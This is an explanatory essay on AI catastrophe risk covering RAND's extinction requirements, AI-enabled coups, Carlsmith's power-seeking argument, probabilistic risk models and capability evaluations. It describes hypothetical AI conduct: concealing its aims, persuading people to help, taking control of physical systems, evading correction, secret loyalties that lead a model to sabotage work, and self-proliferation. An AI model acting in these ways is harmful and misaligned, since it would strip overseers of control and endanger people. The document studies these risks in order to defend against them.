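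RAND, an American research organisation, chose extinction as the outcome to study in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing counterexample would refute it. The team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

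They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate climate change. Nuclear weapons looked the least capable of killing everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions could not reach everybody, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

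Vermeer's team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that someone could probably design pathogens with a death rate close to 100%. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the outbreak, and the AI would have to reach them too. According to the full report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

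Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a large enough release would leave nowhere for people to live. The authors called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would help bring it about. Of the three technologies, this one has the clearest path to extinction and the least obvious role for AI.

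This badly weakened the hypothesis, although press coverage and Vermeer's article stress how hard extinction would be. Vermeer also writes that it is not absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone.

### Four requirements, one of them a goal

Vermeer's team concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It must aim to cause extinction. It must control key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It must persuade people to help, and it must hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed. Finally, it must keep running without people to maintain it, because power stations and data centres would stop as society collapsed, before the AI had found all the survivors.

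Vermeer calls all four requirements capabilities, but the first is a goal, so it belongs with propensity, and a test of what a system can do would not detect it. The second, control of physical systems, is partly an ability and partly an affordance, because it depends on what people have connected to a network. In separate work on robotics, RAND researchers raise the possibility that a single software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. In that case, a system could meet the second requirement overnight without becoming more capable.

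The last requirement is the most original, and neither Shevlane and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues include it in their capability lists. Self-proliferation comes closest, but a system that copies itself to rented servers still relies on people to run the power stations and make the spare parts. Anyone working back from extinction has to ask who would keep the electricity running after people had died, a question that someone listing a model's dangerous abilities would have little reason to consider.

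### Would the lack of one requirement be enough?

Vermeer claims that an AI without all four would fail. This is plausible for the three technologies his team studied. The full report is more careful than his article and applies the point about intent only to those three scenarios, where extinction would not be plausible unless "an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The actor could be a person, so even in these scenarios the AI would not need to have the objective itself.

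Other routes may not need such an objective. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios by whether a state, an institution, a few individuals, an AI or nobody intends to kill. In the story where nobody does, robots win legal rights, take over nearly all work and become the main producers and consumers. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops, and people who no longer have money or votes starve. For this to happen, legislatures must grant the rights, and people must let themselves lose political power without using it to protect their food supply. The story is weak evidence that extinction would happen this way, but it shows that such an objective is not logically necessary.

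In another of their scenarios, rival states program drone fleets to respond automatically to border violations. Each counterattack crosses another red line, and the war spreads until almost everyone is dead. Although no state meant to kill everyone, Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional because the states meant to kill some people.

Part of the disagreement with RAND comes from the word "almost". Critch and Tsimerman include outcomes that leave a few people alive, so a disaster with 800,000 survivors could meet their definition but would not meet RAND's. If survivors are allowed, the requirement that the AI run without human support also matters much less, because the AI would not need to outlast the electricity grid in order to find the remaining communities.

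The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that Vermeer's team gave no reason why a very advanced AI should limit itself to three technologies. It also argued that an AI could take control by killing relatively few people. Its example was the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. Once in control, the AI could cause extinction by any means it liked, and a reply under the post adds that the AI would be in no hurry.

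If this criticism is right, an AI could meet some of the requirements after a takeover, much as Bostrom's seed AI acquires its superpowers along the way. Once in power, it could order people to build the robots that would later maintain it, and it would have much less to hide. A system that lacked two of the four requirements would therefore be harmless only temporarily.

The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker than it looks. Germany had an army inside the Netherlands and could credibly threaten to bomb more cities. An AI would need similar force or a substitute, and the Observatory only sketches possibilities such as manipulating the media or hiring people with stolen money. The occupation also ended after five years, and an argument that loss of control leads to extinction has to assume that the AI stays in control for much longer.

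One commenter under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* defended RAND for deliberately choosing a narrow scope, and another asked for a concrete example of a strategy it had missed. Both points are fair. Vermeer's team had said it was interested only in complete extinction, and the Observatory admits that its own account is speculative. The team also knew that studying one technology at a time can understate the danger. According to passages quoted in The Sociable, it thought that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill nearly everyone, and that a much smaller population could fall victim to the next natural disaster. The team's work makes extinction by any one of the methods it studied look very hard, but it is not evidence about other methods.

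The four requirements are of little help in assessing catastrophes short of extinction, which the team had excluded from the start. A war using every nuclear weapon in the world fails RAND's test, yet it would far exceed the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues count as extreme. The month-long blackout could happen without the goal of extinction or an AI that can survive without people. RAND covers such harms in other work. In a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and three other threats. In another RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

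### What a coup would require

A coup is less severe than extinction and has different requirements. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

At present, a coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey the plotters, officials have to carry out their orders, and workers have to keep the economy going. When troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, civil servants refused to help, a general strike paralysed the city, and the new regime collapsed within days. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, because robots could replace the soldiers and AI systems could do the work of the officials and other workers.

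"AI-Enabled Coups" focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning. A small group could use such AI to build its own armed force without engineers who might alert the authorities. It could also hack the state's military robots, disabling some and taking over others. To help the group win and keep political control, an AI adviser could look for weak points in the constitution, plan propaganda and suggest which institutions to win over first. The group might not need overwhelming force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

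The authors identify three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. An army in a hurry might, for example, buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for what to do when the two conflict.
- Secret loyalty: a system appears to serve an institution but really serves one person, most likely an executive of the company that built it. It could pass this loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, until the armed forces are using them.
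- Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's.

Exclusive access to the best AI systems and secret loyalties within them make each other worse. An executive with exclusive access could insert a secret loyalty that no outside auditor can find. The secretly loyal system could then widen his advantage by doing poor work for everyone else. Automating AI research contributes to both problems, because it lets a company do without the employees who might have noticed them.

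The evidence for all this was thin when the report came out in April 2025. Davidson and his co-authors said that coups of this kind would require AI far beyond what then existed, and that the two loyalty problems also depended on governments and armed forces using AI widely. Researchers had trained models to conceal their intentions, but the deception was basic, easy to discover, and took a lot of technical work to produce. Better AI might improve detection as well as concealment.

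AI could also make coups harder, because bribes and threats would not sway a robot soldier that reliably refused illegal orders. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, but concedes that this is difficult to specify for a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is.

Running a country would also take more automation than seizing it. A modest force of robots might be enough to occupy the capital, but replacing millions of striking workers would take automation across most of the economy. If military automation came first, a strike like the one that defeated the Kapp Putsch could still work against a robot army, at least for a time, because the plotters would still need workers to keep people fed and the trains running.

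### Who supplies the missing ability

In the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe, a person seeks power and the AI only has to obey. Making AI do what its developers intend would therefore not remove the danger, since the developers might intend it to serve one of them. A misaligned system could also help with a coup and later seize power for itself.

People can supply the planning as well as the intent. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that combine advanced capability, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an understanding of what power would bring them. An intelligence agency could use a system with only advanced capability to break into foreign networks and manipulate public opinion, while its officers decide when to act, when to hide and how to answer countermeasures. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges,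 had no aims of its own, and people spent years planning its use. If AI systems become extremely good at difficult tasks before they become good at independent planning, a catastrophe directed by people could come earlier than one that an AI starts by itself.

The agency and its AI together have all three properties, so they meet the list of requirements. But the division of labour between them still matters for preventing the harm. Officers have to communicate with one another and with the system, which leaves traces, and any of them might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. They can also direct only a limited number of operations at once. An autonomous system would not have these limits, so it might be the greater danger in the long run even if it arrived later.

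Shevlane and colleagues had already noted that a user can make up for what a model lacks. In a coup, the plotter brings the ambition and perhaps a position of power, and the AI in turn makes up for the followers he lacks. Assessing either the model or the plotter alone would miss what the other contributes. Trials of people working with AI can measure some of these joint abilities, but a realistic trial of a coup would be very hard to run.

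People and an AI could divide RAND's four requirements in the same way. A fanatic could provide the objective and a company the physical systems, while the AI handled the persuasion. The remaining requirement, survival without human support, is much harder to obtain from other people, because they would die too.

### Points of defence, and routes that nobody listed

A defender who knows what a plan requires can stop it by taking away any one of those things. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against a human attacker. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up for an uncertain risk, but the four requirements themselves do not determine whether a halt is justified.

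For coups, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. It also recommends that companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best capabilities with several independent parties. The advice on sharing conflicts with the precaution of keeping dangerous models from the public. Withholding a dangerous hacking model makes misuse by outsiders less likely, but it also concentrates the ability in fewer hands. As a compromise, Davidson and his co-authors propose widening access only to a few parties who can check one another.

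A condition found by working backwards may be necessary only for the routes that the researchers considered. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway but can leave others open. Davidson and his co-authors describe their own paths to a coup as "not exhaustive". Critch and Tsimerman claim that their five categories cover every case, which is possible because they sort only by intent. But a defender can't tell from a category such as "nobody intended it" what in particular to guard. They also left out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, because it involves no killing.

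Conditions that follow from the outcome itself are more reliable than those that depend on a particular technology, because they hold whatever the method. Extinction requires that no isolated community lasts long enough to recover, and a coup requires that the rest of the armed forces cannot or will not intervene. Helping remote communities survive on their own, or dividing the command of an army, therefore offers some protection even against a plan nobody has thought of.

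## Turning a scenario into a probability

A government that fears the blackout could spend money on network security, on training engineers to distrust reassuring phone calls, or on spare transformers. To choose between them, it needs to know roughly how likely each step of the scenario is, and how far the overall probability would fall if that step became harder. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk modeling" to mean both building scenarios and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. It treats a capability score as an input to such a model. If an AI system solves 80% of the tasks in a hacking test, that figure alone isn't enough to estimate how many blackouts to expect.

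### How probabilities combine

For a conjunctive scenario with conditions A, B and C, the chain rule gives the probability that all three hold:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is true whatever the connection between the conditions. If they are independent, so that learning about one does not change the odds of the others, the rule shortens to the product P(A) × P(B) × P(C). For a disjunctive scenario with independent alternatives, it is easiest to work out the chance that every alternative fails and subtract it from 1. If the alternatives have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

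1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An AI system's abilities are unlikely to be independent, and a wrong assumption here can do more damage than a bad estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the abilities to break in, persuade and plan all depend on one common cause, a general advance in training methods that has a 0.3 chance of arriving within some period. If the advance arrives, each ability appears with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, each appears with probability 0.05. The abilities have no other connection, so each has the same overall probability:

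0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

Anyone who treats them as independent will cube this figure and conclude that a system with all three abilities has a probability of about 0.028. The correct calculation keeps the world with the advance apart from the world without it:

0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.219

That is nearly eight times as high, because the abilities usually arrive together or not at all. The chain rule gives the same answer. If a system can break in, the advance has probably happened, so the chance that the system can also persuade rises from 0.305 to about 0.80. If it can do both, the chance that it can plan is about 0.89. A regulator who assessed each ability separately would get all three probabilities right but badly underestimate the danger.

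A common cause has the opposite effect on a disjunctive scenario, making it less likely. If any one of the three abilities were enough for the blackout, the formula for independent alternatives would give a probability of 0.66. The true figure is about 0.40, because without the advance all three abilities are usually missing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that general intelligence brings every ability at once, which amounts to assuming a very strong common cause.

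In a second route to a blackout, saboteurs might cut enough power lines by hand, with a probability of 0.10 that doesn't depend on progress in AI. The chance of a blackout by either route is then 1 − (1 − 0.219) × (1 − 0.10), or about 0.30. Using the mistaken figure of 0.028 for the first route would give about 0.13, less than half the correct result.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

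Engineers usually draw such calculations as diagrams. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

A fault tree starts with the harm at the top and works back to its causes, much as the RAND team did with extinction. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. From the tree, an analyst can read off the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that would cause the harm but would no longer be enough if any one event were removed.

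Suppose the system can cause the blackout either by breaking in, persuading and planning by itself, or by breaking in and leaving the rest to a skilled accomplice. The minimal cut sets are {break-in, persuasion, planning} and {break-in, accomplice}. Both include the break-in, so a grid that nobody can break into is safe from both. Training the engineers helps much less, because the accomplice may have other ways to keep people from taking the alarms seriously.

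Because both routes require the break-in, their probabilities cannot be combined as if they were independent. If an accomplice is available with probability 0.2, independently of everything else, the assisted route has a probability of 0.305 × 0.2, or 0.061. The correct total for the two routes is then about 0.24, whereas the formula for independent alternatives would give about 0.27. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore calculate the probability of shared events directly when routes overlap.

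An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with an initiating event, such as a successful break-in, and branching wherever a safeguard may work or fail. Monitoring might miss the intruder with probability 0.5, operators might then fail to isolate the damaged part of the grid with probability 0.4, and repair crews might need more than a month with probability 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.02. Drawing an event tree makes an analyst consider the defenders at every branch, whereas a list of dangerous capabilities includes only what the attacker can do.

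A Bayesian network can represent both kinds of tree as well as common causes. It consists of events joined by arrows, and each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that point to it. The example with the advance in training methods is a small Bayesian network, in which arrows run from the advance to the three abilities and from the abilities to the blackout.

Networks of this kind are especially useful when new evidence comes in. Suppose a test shows that a system can break in. The probability that it has all three abilities then rises from 0.219 to about 0.72, because the result is also evidence that the advance has happened. An analyst who assumed the abilities were independent would raise it only from 0.028 to 0.093.

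Bayesian networks have two serious drawbacks for modelling AI risk. First, their arrows cannot form a loop, so an ordinary network cannot directly represent a system that improves AI research, which produces a better system, which improves the research further. An analyst can work around this by giving every event a separate copy for each period, but the network then grows quickly. Second, the table of probabilities for an event doubles in size with each yes-or-no cause added. An event with three such causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024.

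### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the chain rule to AI takeover. It concerns the systems described earlier, which combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. To have the other two properties, the system must make plans using a model of the world that is reasonably accurate about what it would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people.

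He then asked how likely it was that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the question into six premises.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
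| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called his estimates unstable, and he later raised the total to more than 10%.

Only the top row is about whether the combination of abilities will exist. Carlsmith gave the three properties a single probability, so he did not have to say how strongly they depend on one another. The middle rows are mostly about propensity and whether people correct the systems in time. The two 40% estimates lower the total the most, and a capability test could not supply either of them.

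The total also covers only disasters in which a misaligned AI system seeks power. It excludes a coup by people using obedient AI, or an automated war between states, unless a misaligned system is also seeking power. The probability of AI catastrophe in general could therefore be much higher, even if the probability of Carlsmith's scenario is low.

### Whether long chains make the total too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any event can look improbable if someone divides it into enough stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies. He thinks the result tends to be too low because people estimate the later stages without really imagining that the earlier ones have happened, are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1, and overlook routes to the outcome that bypass a stage.

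His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six stages that Trump would have to survive, and a 50% chance at each gives just under 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong, but the reasoning was weak because a candidate who had survived five stages would clearly be a strong one, and his chance at the sixth should have been well above 50%.

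Excessive caution about high probabilities can matter just as much. If an event has ten stages that should each be assigned a probability of 0.99, its overall probability is about 0.90. An analyst who assigns each stage 0.9 to avoid sounding overconfident gets about 0.35.

Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the premises above it, as the chain rule requires, but the estimates could still be wrong. To judge the fifth premise, for example, he had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Governments in that world would be alarmed, which lowers the probability of disempowerment, but they would also have deployed those systems despite the warning signs, which raises it. The total is sensitive to judgements like this. Raising the first five estimates to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% gives almost 20%, nearly four times Carlsmith's original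 result, although no estimate rises by more than 20 percentage points.

Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to how people choose the stages and estimate their probabilities, not to multiplication. If the conditional estimates are good and the catastrophe can't happen without every stage, the product is correct however small it is. One way to check the estimates is to merge two stages, estimate them as one, and see whether the total changes. A large change means at least one of the estimates needs more thought.

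Nate Soares objected in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that a good outcome, rather than ruin, requires many things to go right. People must solve the technical problem of making AI safe, the organisation that builds the AI must use the solution, and the rest of the world must let it do so. Failure at any one would be enough for ruin. If each had a 0.7 chance of going right and they were independent, the probability of all three going right would be 0.34, leaving a 0.66 probability of ruin.

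Carlsmith and Soares cannot both be right about the total, since the probabilities of catastrophe and of its absence must add up to 1. Logic doesn't favour either way of dividing up the question. The answer depends on whether each failure on Soares's list is enough by itself to cause catastrophe. Each one is enough if an unsafe system will take over unless someone has solved the technical problem beforehand, and nobody gets a second try. If people can notice a badly behaved system, restrict it and train a better one, a technical failure leads to disaster only when control also fails, and the scenario is conjunctive again. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises leave room for that kind of correction.

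Correlation also weakens Soares's calculation. Just as a common cause makes dangerous abilities arrive together, competent institutions would make success more likely on all three counts. If the separate estimates of 0.7 are correct, the chance that everything goes right is therefore probably higher than 0.34.

### From a benchmark score to the chance of a successful attack

Carlsmith's estimates were one person's judgement about events that nobody has seen. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried a similar calculation where there is more to go on, namely crime with the help of AI. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues object that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do without estimating the resulting risk. They propose a method in six steps:

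1. Choose scenarios by combining kinds of attacker, target and attack. Their examples allow 560 combinations, from which they select a few that are realistic and representative.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these figures for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
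4. Choose benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that bear on the abilities involved.
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times, and combine them to find how widely the total could vary.

In December 2025 the organisation published nine models of cyber attacks built in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers amateurs sending fraudulent emails, criminals extorting money from companies, skilled groups sabotaging infrastructure, and one state spying on another. It gives the full calculation for one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of small companies and demand a ransom.

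Without AI, such an attack has nine stages that can fail. The best guesses for the chance of success at each stage range from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes about $0.8 million of damage, the expected damage is $102 million a year. Murray and colleagues checked this against reported ransom payments. They believe roughly 3,000 people are active in the trade. If all of them earned as much as the members of these ten groups, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. This suggests that the estimate has the right order of magnitude, though it cannot show that the figure for any particular stage is right.

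Getting from a benchmark to a probability is harder. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software weaknesses. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For a given task, each expert imagined a model that reliably solves it and everything easier but usually fails at anything harder, then estimated how often criminals with full access to that model would get through a particular stage. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their estimates and made new ones.

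The best guess for the probability of getting into a small company's network without AI was 60%. The most likely value was 66% with AI at the level of the best systems of October 2025, and 77% with AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. These probabilities are the estimator's judgements, not measurements of AI breaking into companies. The estimator uses the benchmark score to decide what kind of AI to imagine.

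That judgement sometimes has little to do with the test. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for the ransom negotiation, so they tied it to Cybench because some of Cybench's puzzles involve cryptography, and good encryption might strengthen the criminals' bargaining position. They concede that the connection is poor. The lack of a suitable benchmark is a serious gap for scenarios that depend on persuasion.

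A language model, not human experts, estimated those figures. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and one scenario required 50 estimates from each of them per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts instead. They compared the two methods on the ransom scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as theirs. If the human experts are the better guide, the risk models for those eight scenarios may understate the danger.

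The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for easy and difficult tasks. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks became harder, which suggests they did not know what to infer from an AI's ability to solve those tasks.

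### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, because AI was already good at writing personal messages and collecting information about the recipients. If AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the expected damage would be considerably higher still. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

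For sabotage at large infrastructure sites, which resembles the blackout, the simulated experts consistently wrote that AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with the most sophisticated break-ins. They said a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. This is a bottleneck in the strict sense, so risk could stay nearly flat for some time and then rise quickly, even if the AI's ability improved steadily.

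In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and extortion of large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for the world without AI, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average. Murray and colleagues recognise that the decrease is partly a product of the method.

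The results are very uncertain. For criminals using late-2025 AI to extort small companies, the simulated experts' estimates put the yearly damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (5th to 95th percentile). With AI that solves every benchmark task, the most likely value rises from $103 million to $196 million, a tiny change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The increase could still be real, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many criminal groups there are, affects both figures in the same way.

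SaferAI asks readers not to base decisions on its exact numbers. Several of its simplifications matter especially for combinations of abilities. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues asked the experts to estimate each stage assuming only that the previous one had succeeded. This gives the right total if nobody can reach a stage without completing all the earlier ones, but the total can be too low where stages share a hidden cause. In the common-cause example, the same shortcut would give 0.196 for the three abilities instead of 0.219. Estimating every stage for the same level of AI reduces this problem because it accounts for the AI's level as a shared cause, though not for others such as the criminals' skill.

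SaferAI also made no allowance for routes to harm that nobody had listed. Standard Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for these, a small probability that the harm happens in some way outside the model, but SaferAI set it to zero. SaferAI also left out any response by defenders, assumed that attackers could get round the safeguards on AI models, and did not model rare but enormous losses separately. That last omission probably matters most for catastrophe. If one attack in a thousand caused a month-long blackout and the rest caused minor losses, the blackout could account for most of the expected damage, yet an expert thinking of a typical attack would hardly take it into account.

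### Bottlenecks and interactions

SaferAI begins with attacks that have already happened often, which gives it data but may lead it to miss new combinations. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors, starts from the AI system instead. According to a summary by Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they consider whether it could be a bottleneck, how it interacts with the others, and what harm could come from the system being good or bad at it. They trace routes to harm both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.

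Lists of dangerous capabilities leave out harm from incompetence. A system that is excellent at breaking into networks but poor at predicting the consequences might cause a far longer blackout than whoever ordered the attack wanted. Better prediction would make that accident less likely, but it would also make a deliberate attack easier to plan.

Wisakanto and her co-authors place each risk in broad bands that span orders of magnitude rather than giving precise probabilities. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. When evidence is thin, broad bands avoid implying more precision than it supports, but the uncertainty still multiplies. If each of the three factors could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The formula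 also treats the capability as a single item, so assessors can include their analysis of how capabilities interact only through the scenarios they choose. Murray and colleagues comment that the approach is systematic but may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

The word "bottleneck" can mean different things in such models. A study by Rodriguez and colleagues, which Murray's methodology paper describes, defines it by cost, as any step that uses at least 10% of an attacker's resources. In a probability model, the bottleneck is the step most likely to fail, and an attacker gains most by improving that step. In SaferAI's ransom scenario without AI, making the 50% stage certain would double the chance of success from 6.4% to 12.8%, while making one of the 90% stages certain would raise it only to 7.1%.

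A defender who halves the attacker's chance of success at any stage halves the attacker's overall chance, however hard that stage is. A government protecting the grid should therefore look for the stage where halving that chance costs least, which may not be the attacker's bottleneck. It should also prefer a stage that appears in many cut sets, because the attacker can avoid one that appears in only a few.

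### Checking the numbers without waiting for a catastrophe

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modelling. Murray, one of its corresponding authors, builds the kind of model it criticises. The paper mainly covers the misuse of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and part of the risk of losing control.

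Dependence between abilities is one problem the participants left open. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. But estimating every connection soon becomes impractical, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and experts would have to judge each pair with hardly any data. An analyst may do better to model a few common causes, as in the example above, than to estimate every correlation.

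Choosing how detailed to make the model involves a similar dilemma. Experts find a narrow step easier to judge than a whole attack, and a detailed model shows where safeguards would help. But Murray's methodology paper points out that every subdivision excludes some possibilities that an expert might have allowed for when judging the larger step. This is one of the errors in Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, and it can make a more detailed model's overall probability lower and less accurate. The workshop participants doubted that greater complexity is worthwhile given the evidence now available.

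Nobody can list every scenario, so many current models may give only a lower bound on the total risk. That is enough for some purposes. A precaution that greatly reduces the damage in every modelled scenario is probably worth taking even if other scenarios exist. But a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs an upper bound, which a sum over selected scenarios cannot provide. In aviation, US regulators can require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. They can do this because engineers understand the parts of an aircraft and have long records of how they fail, whereas no comparable record exists for AI systems.

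Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against decades of floods, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, and waiting for enough of them to occur would mean failing to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each estimate to see whether the conclusion changes, or building several models on different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage, yet in both, better network security may prevent more of it than training would. The government in the blackout example could act on that shared result without knowing which damage estimate is right.

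Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share a mistake. If they all assume that abilities are independent, they may all rank a scenario too low when it needs three abilities. The same concern applies to simulated experts, since copies of one language model can repeat the same error while playing different experts. Jackson and colleagues add that the language models making the estimates are the kind of system whose danger is being assessed, so a more capable one might give biased estimates of the risk, or even have reason to misstate it.

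Some of the numbers can be tested directly. An uplift trial can check the estimate for a single step. If experts had predicted that AI would raise novices' success rate from 20% to 60% and the trial found 25%, the model would need correcting at that step and probably at others the same experts had judged. Predictions about common crimes can also be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyber attacks. If the yearly figures did not change, the model would need revising. A forecast of "significant" harm would be harder to test because almost any result would fit it.

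## Tests of single capabilities, and the thresholds built on them

SaferAI's experts had to use an AI system's scores on tests of hacking alone to judge how it would do in a whole attack. Most evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from such tests of a single capability. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set an early template in 2024 with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models separately for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to change its own software to help with a task. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capability.

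### Isolating one ability

Testers isolate an ability by supplying everything else the task needs. To test the persuasion step of the blackout, they would put the model in a chat with an engineer and tell it which alarms to explain away. The score would then measure how well the model persuades once somebody has arranged the conversation. In the real scenario, arranging the conversation might be harder than persuading the engineer.

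Testers also choose how closely a test resembles real use. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* measures hacking in three tiers: multiple-choice questions about security, hacking puzzles, and attack code that has to work when the testers run it. A model can answer many questions about software weaknesses correctly and still be unable to exploit them, so a high score on the first tier is weak evidence of ability on the third.

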